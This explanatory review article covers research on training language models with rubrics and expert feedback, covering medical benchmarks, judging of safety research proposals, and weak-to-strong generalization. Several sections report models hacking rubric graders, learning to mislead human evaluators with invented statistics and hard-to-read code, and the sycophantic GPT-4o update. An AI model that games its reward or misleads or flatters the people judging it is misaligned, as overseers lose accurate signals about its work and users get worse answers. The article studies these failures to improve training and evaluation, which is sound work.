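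They conclude that models trained by imitation memorise rubrics and don't generalise reliably. This conclusion is too strong, because other groups have since had more success. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 70 billion weights on 534,000 medical examples, mostly with answers written by another model. Its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. When adjusted for answer length, the score rose from 35.7% to 40.3%, so longer answers explain more than half of the original gain.

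*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared imitation with an ordinary rubric reward on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Imitation raised the HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, while the rubric reward raised it to 31.9. But imitation also lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the rubric reward. The pilot study probably failed because 3,000 questions were too few, not because imitation can't teach a model to answer medical questions.

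### OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI runs the largest programme of this kind for which figures are public. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who had by then reviewed over 700,000 sample answers. The physicians judge whether each answer is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and whether it should have told the patient to see a doctor. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

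OpenAI uses automatic monitors to look for factual problems in ChatGPT's health answers. The share of answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, although OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate.

This figure does not isolate the effect of the physicians' work, because OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May and credits both the physicians and advances in its models. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the physicians' feedback, as Lyu and colleagues did on a small scale for editing. OpenAI says that the feedback becomes criteria for measuring answers, but does not say whether those criteria serve as a training reward. Measurement can still improve a model by helping developers choose which version to release or which faults to work on. A fall in flagged problems equals a fall in errors only if the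 monitors catch the same share of errors in both models' answers.

HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test, covers the work of clinicians: consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
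| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4 alone beat the physicians by 4.4 points. The other 10.9 points of the lead came with the clinical product, which includes a search function for medical literature. OpenAI built the test and sells the product that came first, which is a good reason to want independent results. It has published the test for others to use. The choice of cases probably didn't favour the models, because about a third came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A bias towards thorough, checklist-like answers seems a more likely problem. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, newer evaluations on HealthBench penalise long answers, which should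 reduce this bias.

Before launching the product, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work. The doctors rated 99.6% of the answers, all but about 28, as safe and accurate. This figure measures how often doctors approved of the answers, which may differ from how often the answers were correct.

### Training against a weak grader

A model can earn a higher rubric reward by writing better answers, or by writing answers that the grader wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how much each contributed. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub. Language models wrote RubricHub's rubrics, so the experiment tests the training method, not the quality of doctors' criteria.

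In one run the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and in another it was the much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, they agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% and 92% of criteria respectively. Every 25 steps of training, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and calculated:

rejected share = new points that all three panel members reject / all new points

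With the weak grader, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the points that the policy's answers gained between checks. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the course of training, and in a parallel experiment on science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine.

The model trained with the weak grader still improved on HealthBench, from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% after 200 steps. It then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its score from the weak grader kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.6%.

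GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had fairly similar macro-F1 scores as graders, 76.3 and 80.2, when checked against medical experts' own verdicts. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected. A check on ordinary answers doesn't predict these errors well, because training moves the policy towards answers that the grader wrongly credits.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the grader's mistake. The examples here are invented to fit the feverish baby:

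| The grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a same-day visit and the reason for it, but the answer gives no reason |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against ibuprofen, and the answer just recommends something else |
| Accepts something vaguely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks what temperature counts as a fever, and the answer says that fevers can be serious |

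The proportions were nearly the same for both graders and throughout training, so the better grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. Splitting each compound criterion in two would presumably prevent many of the mistakes in the top row, but it would also create more small items from which a policy can collect points.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a grader, one at a time, to study their effects. Each fault added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Training on HealthBench with a clean grader raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the grader rewarded self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. But a bonus for a particular layout never led to reward hacking on HealthBench, perhaps because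 the model hardly ever produced that layout by chance, so there was nothing to reinforce.

Developers could limit the damage by stopping in time, but the weak grader's scores give no sign of when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy itself. They show it the rubric, have it write an answer, and compare how likely it would be to write the same answer with and without the rubric:

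gap = average log probability per piece of a word without the rubric − the same average with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.8, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the criteria, what it would write if it could see them. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. Calculating it doesn't require an outside judge, so even a developer with a weak grader could use it.

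### What the rubric leaves out

Even with the strong grader, the answers got worse in most ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel rate answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
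| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

In the rubrics, criteria that called for a particular fact, disclaimer or style carried 90.2% of the points, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, criteria of the second kind carry 22.5%. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that an answer about fever should mention, but not every false statement it might contain.

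During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of these criteria made more claims and contained more false ones, though the proportion of false claims hardly changed. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 55 claims contains nearly three.

All the judges here were language models, and each training run was done only once. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal with different models and three runs of each. Training raised its smaller model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the benchmark's consensus criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria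 for that question. One was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor in text.

The same paper tested what the reward encourages by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Mentioning an extra item from the rubric, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test made almost no difference. Training on this reward would therefore do little to keep key advice in the answers, and would encourage padding them with medical terms.

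Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training after about 20 steps, which may have protected their models, since most of the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came within 50. Training with their physician-edited rubrics also raised the small model's score from 15.0 to 39.7 on a test of difficult general questions, which doesn't use medical rubrics. But model judges tend to favour long answers on that test too, and the main decisions could have got worse even with a higher HealthBench score.

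### Attempts to repair the reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. It proposes grouping related criteria and giving points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

For the feverish baby, the same-day visit and the danger signs could form one group, worth 15 points. The other group, worth 11, would be asking about the temperature, advising normal feeds and not suggesting ibuprofen. Answer A, which recommends a doctor's visit but also suggests ibuprofen, would then score 15 / 26 = 0.58. Answer B, which never mentions a doctor, would score 11 / 26 = 0.42. A plain sum over the same points gave them nearly equal scores of 0.65 and 0.62.

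The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points. The paper compared it with simpler changes on the same medical questions:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score | Score on the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
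| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Capping the length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved the decisions, and changing the weights didn't help. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score for the whole list did about as well as ProRubric, so all-or-nothing marking probably isn't essential. It seems to matter more that no criterion earns points by itself. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like InstructGPT's, protected the decisions only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

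With all of these rewards, the decisions were still worse than before training. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, because extra material can earn points in another group. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics omit. Both explanations can hold, because changing how points are added up recovers part of the loss, and much of the rest may come from false or needless sentences that no criterion penalizes.

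Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise such sentences directly. Their reward, FORK, combines the usual rubric score, which they call recall, with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. When the two count equally, the formula is:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that covers 90% of the rubric with a precision of only 20% gets 0.33, while one with 70% coverage and 60% precision gets 0.65. To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader gives each criterion one unit of credit and splits it among the sentences that address that criterion. If four sentences say to keep feeding the baby, each gets a quarter. The grader counts a sentence as unnecessary if its credit is below a threshold the grader sets.

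Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight model as Mahmoud and colleagues, also on medical questions from RubricHub. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time with the usual reward, compared with 68.0% with FORK. On HealthBench questions, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. The FORK-trained model's answers covered about as much of the rubric as before and were 2.6 times shorter, so cutting text can work if the reward distinguishes useful sentences from padding.

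This is the most promising of the remedies, but the judge was GPT-5.4 rather than a panel of physicians. FORK also requires more of its grader than an ordinary rubric does, because the grader has to determine correctly whether each medical claim is true, including claims the doctors didn't think to list. Nadkarni's warning about errors shared by model and grader applies to all of these judgments.

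## AI safety research proposals: when expert opinion is the only standard

Doctors can sometimes tell from a patient's recovery whether their advice was right. People who choose between research proposals rarely find out whether they chose well, because carrying out even one proposal can take months and nobody learns how the rejected one would have gone. This is even harder in AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, because many of its questions concern systems that don't exist yet. Developers want AI models to do some of this research, so they need to know whether models can recognise a good proposal. Often they can only compare a model's choices with those of experienced researchers.

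### The TASTE test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), released in August by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, makes this comparison. The researchers took 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well on tests and then fail in real use. They discarded poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, and the experts judged only these 135.

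The experts were ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Their judgements became a test in four steps:

1. Four experts separately scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that the same expert had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That expert's preference became the gold answer.
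4. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten comparisons. Without this limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166.

This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared the gold answers with scores from experts who had judged the same proposals without discussing them with the first expert. The scores agreed with the gold answers on 77% of the 85 pairs where this comparison was possible.

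Models did much worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the gold answer on 60% of pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they, like the experts, were told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same one. But there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more right answers.

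Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reports that two of them scored near chance and one below it.

### What 92 pairs can show

Someone who tosses a coin for each of the 92 pairs will get between 37 and 55 right (40–60%) about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range, and every other model's is inside it. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If 19 people tossed coins, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one got 55 or more right, so Fable 5's score is weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all.

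Nor does the test show that the other models can't. A model has to get at least 56 pairs right to score above the coin-tossing range, and this is how often it would do so if the pairs were independent:

| Model's true accuracy | Chance of getting 56 or more right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 55% | 15% |
| 60% | 47% |
| 65% | 83% |
| 70% | 98% |
| 77% | over 99.9% |

The test would almost certainly detect a model that judged proposals as well as the experts do, but more than half the time it would miss a model with a true accuracy of 60%. Detecting that model four times out of five would take about 200 independent pairs.

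The 17-point difference between Fable 5 and the experts is more convincing. If the pairs were independent, the 95% range for the true difference would be about 4 to 30 points. They aren't, because one expert's odd opinion of a single proposal can affect ten pairs. If this overlap halves the information in the test, the range widens to −2 to 36 points. The comparison also favours the experts a little, because only they had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

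The November scores don't show that models are getting worse. Guessing produces a score below 50% nearly half the time, and a model would have to get 36 or fewer pairs right before its score would be evidence that it was doing worse than guessing.

### Disagreement as a ceiling

Before the discussions, the experts agreed on only 53% of preferences, barely better than chance, when preferences were counted regardless of confidence. They agreed on 68% of the preferences that an expert held with strong confidence after discussion. Agreement rose further when the scores also had to be two points apart.

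This disagreement limits how well any model can score. Suppose that each pair has an answer that most experts would favour, and that each expert independently arrives at it with probability p. Two experts then agree when both arrive at it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A model that always gave the majority's answer would match one expert's labels with probability p. Solving the formula gives:

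| Agreement between two experts | Best score for a model that gives the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

Even a model that predicted the majority opinion perfectly would have scored only about 62% on the experts' original judgements, though it could reach about 87% on TASTE. To score higher, it would have to predict how particular experts disagree with the majority.

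Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one expert had misread the proposal. In 23%, the experts disagreed on a factual question, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A conversation can clear up a misreading, and an experiment can show whether a technique works. But neither can determine how much novelty should count, and a majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

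### Methods judged by their results

Solutions to some safety problems can be tested directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one fault at a time in a small model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked how the model's scores changed. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

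The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, averaged over several runs. Methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

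This doesn't mean the agents were better at judging which ideas would work, because an agent that can try many methods and measure each one doesn't need to know in advance which is best. In one run on deception, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts. At 30 minutes each, that is about 75 hours of training, whereas a person with eight hours could fit in at most 16 attempts one after another.

When a trial can measure whether a technique works in half an hour, experts don't have to predict the outcome, so their disagreements about it matter much less. But someone has to choose which techniques to try if each trial takes a team six months, and a poor choice wastes months of work.

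Experts still have to decide what to measure. A model that refused to answer anything would never lie, so a benchmark for deception could reward a useless model. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the agents to largely preserve the model's general abilities, but someone had to think of that requirement. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people must still choose which measures are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI and classes how to measure safety as conceptual research, which depends more on judgement.

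Results can also be used to test judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs and interprets experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human attempt at the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing. The uncertainty is large, with only 24 experts and eight problems, but even the low end of the 95% range (1.15 to 4.37) is above the experts' level.

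Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the original TASTE study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differ. In Sherburn's test, the problem is fixed and the model learns from each experiment before designing the next, whereas in TASTE the model judges a written plan without any results. A model could therefore be good at choosing experiments and still disagree with ten researchers about which project deserves funding.

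### Fitting a model to one expert

If experts disagree, a developer could give up on a common standard and train a model to judge as one particular expert would. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three in language technology and six in the IT industry. The experts scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size, then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for some example scores.

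The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and counted a prediction as right only if it exactly matched the expert's score. Without any information about the experts, the model matched one of them 34% of the time and another only 2%. For one expert, training on that expert's own scores raised the match from 9% to 46%. For another, no method did better than 23%.

The experts' explanations were less useful. Lin and colleagues gave the model a description of each expert through model editing, a technique that inserts information by changing selected weights. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of her background improved the match for one expert by two percentage points, made no difference for another and lowered it for the other seven, by as much as 13 points. The experts may rely on knowledge that they can't easily put into words. They also wrote down their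 criteria after scoring, so some may be justifications they came up with later. The technique may also have contributed, since its inventors designed it to insert facts rather than standards of judgement.

Individual experts' scores were easier to predict for qualities that depend on the proposal's content than for those that require outside knowledge or a value judgement. Lin and colleagues also describe expert judgement as unstable over time, which sets another limit on how accurately scores can be predicted. If an expert would give a proposal a 4 on 70% of days and a 3 on the rest, the best possible prediction of her score is right 70% of the time.

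### Making written feedback go further

Reinforcement learning can use over 100,000 scored answers, far more than a few experts could read. Ye and Benton (*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, 2026) tested how far a smaller number of written reviews could replace those scores. Claude Opus, a strong model, stood in for the expert. One weaker model learned to write short stories, and another learned to plan the first experiment for a safety research proposal.

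The weaker model trains against a grader of about its own strength. Once training has pushed the grader's scores too far from the expert's, the expert reviews some new answers, the researchers update the grader, and training continues. This is close to the remedy for over-optimization that Gao and colleagues calculated but did not test. The researchers update the grader either by adding a rubric based on the reviews to its instructions or by training it to reproduce the reviews in full.

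They measured success like this:

gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

The best achievable score comes from having the expert score every answer. For stories, it was 39 points above the starting score, so recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points. These were the main results:

| Grader | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
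|---|---|---|
| Weak model without updates | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric based on reviews | 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on reviews | 80%, with 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on more reviews | 100%, with 3 times fewer | – |

The method with the 50-fold saving therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement. For research plans, the rubric was no better than the weak grader alone. Training the grader required more reviews but worked much better.

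The savings would matter a great deal with human experts. Even with the 50-fold saving, stories required about 3,000 reviews. If each review took 20 minutes at Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, 3,000 would cost $86,000, compared with $4.3 million for 50 times as many. Most of the reviews did not go into the rubrics. Each rubric drew on ten reviews, while choosing among candidate rubrics took 800 and each check for over-optimization took about 100.

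Graders that learned only the expert's numerical scores were much easier for the policy to exploit than graders that also learned from the text of the reviews. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, found a similar benefit from explanations for agents that handle customer requests and shop online. A stronger model reviewed each agent's actions, corrected the wrong ones and explained the errors. Training on both the explanations and the corrections raised success by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on the corrections alone. One of the eight comparisons had a gain of 27 points, and without it the average is 5.6.

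These explanations probably worked better than the criteria in Lin and colleagues' questionnaire because each concerned a specific mistake and the reviewer could see information such as the correct actions. Success fell by 7.5 points on average when Zeng and colleagues withheld that information, and reviewers of research proposals have no answer key to consult.

A model is also a more consistent expert than a group of people. When Opus scored the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only four or five points out of 100. Ten researchers who agree on barely half of their preferences would give a grader much less consistent feedback, so a version with human experts would probably need more reviews. Ye and Benton used the same expert to guide training and evaluate the result, so their percentages measure how much the expert's approval rose, not whether the research plans would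 work.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A learner can sometimes become more accurate than the experts who trained it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human expert. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 consistently did better than its supervisor. It performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when they added a term to the loss that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. Ye and Benton's measure of the gap recovered comes from this paper.

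This is possible because a strong model has already learned much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. As with the radiologists, though, only the random errors in the labels cancel out. If the experts all overrate proposals that use a fashionable technique, the learner can detect the technique in the text and will learn to overrate those proposals too. The extra term in OpenAI's loss could reduce this shared error, but only if the model's own assessment of the technique is more accurate than the experts'.

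TASTE hints that models pick up such habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the experts' preferences, the models often resorted to simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples improved only some models' scores.

AI agents have since made a lot of progress on the training problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the correct labels, on a set of chat data. That figure can only be calculated where correct labels exist, and research proposals don't have them. A model that avoided the experts' shared errors would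 score lower on a test like TASTE than one that copied them.

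## Reading and coding tests: whether models learn to persuade their judges

Ye and Benton could measure only how much their expert's approval rose. To find out whether accuracy rises with approval, researchers need tasks with known correct answers that the judges can't see.

If judges miss some kinds of error, training on their approval will favour answers with those errors over answers with errors the judges catch. This could happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of deceiving people.

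### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is 1 if a judge, usually working under a time limit, accepts the answer. The training reward is an automatic score, such as a reward model's, used in place of the judge's decision during training.

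A policy that over-optimizes a reward model may produce text that scores well but any person would reject. That wastes a training run, but developers will probably notice. It's worse if the judges have the same weakness as the training reward, because then the human reward rises too and the model appears to have improved.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of answers with an obvious mistake and 80% of answers with a subtle one:

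| Kind of answer | Before training | Accepted | After training | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Obvious mistake | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle mistake | 10 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 100 | 78 |

The judge's approval rate rises from 57% to 78%, while the model's accuracy stays at 50%. The judge used to accept 12 of the 50 wrong answers and now accepts 33.

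This judge still accepts correct answers most often, so replacing obvious mistakes with correct answers would help the policy more than replacing them with subtle mistakes. Subtle mistakes help mainly when the policy can't find the right answer or the judge can't recognise it.

### More convincing answers about stories and code

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a policy with 7 billion weights chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The gold answers came from people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the second, from the APPS dataset, a similar-sized model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its official tests, 34 on average.

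The reading task had two versions with different reward models. The researchers trained one on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers. There was too little data to train a reward model for coding, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest official tests instead. They chose these tests because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

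To measure the human reward, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork for the reading test, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the coding test, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced an answer before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

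| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, but evaluators accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often in the reading task and 18 points more often in coding. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

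The evaluators weren't getting careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three experiments, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. However, the coding experiment had only ten evaluators, and its result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

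Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent and included invented statistics and selective quotations that evaluators found convincing. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's program for the same problem before reinforcement learning passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

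Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the training setup

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported serious faults in this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on it, but noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

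The code cut the text off after 482 tokens (pieces of words), while the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. A policy that guessed on these and answered all the others correctly would score only about 57%.

The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could assess whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check it. Because the right answer was out of reach and the evidence went unchecked, the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

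Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the version of the reading task that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. (The training curves in their appendix show a rise from 36% to 70%.) So when the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training mostly taught the policy to answer correctly.

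They also tried the new model with the old faults put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they saw no reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls. This suggests that the original result is fragile. But it also undercuts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because the text was missing here too and no reward hacking occurred.

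Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also stricter than the original claim. It excludes cases where accuracy stays flat while arguments become more persuasive, but that is what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human evaluators can show whether this happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

They also did not rerun the reading task with the other reward model, though it had the same blind spot, or the coding experiment, where the faults were milder. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the coding result.

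The original researchers replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a judge with no time to check a long document. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

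Their point about time seems reasonable. A person reading 250 words a minute can read about 750 words in three minutes, or a fifth of an average passage. But she can also search the passage for a quotation that looks suspicious, which the reward model could not do. The 2024 paper should also have discussed these choices. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper never mentions that the policy saw only a fragment.

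The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about training on questions that neither the policy nor the reward model can answer, since the persuasive style the policy learned also worked on real people. Experts who judge work beyond their own abilities may be in a similar position. The coding result is stronger, but it relies on ten students and on a reward that used almost none of the official tests.

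### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. They say user feedback has already caused this in commercial products.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained about the model's flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the model saw "potential" in a cafe serving soggy cereal, a business idea that a user had suggested to make fun of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers use the term sycophancy for going along with what a user believes or wants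 at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

The update's training included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, published no figures, and said changes to the model's memory and training data may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

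Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though its automatic test results looked good and users in a small trial preferred the new version. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

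The trial measured users' approval, which was also part of what the model was trained to get, so it couldn't show whether users were approving of the wrong things. It's easy to see why OpenAI gave measurements from real users more weight than a few testers' vaguer doubts, but the testers' ratings were not the new reward. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and has since said that it would add one and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour.

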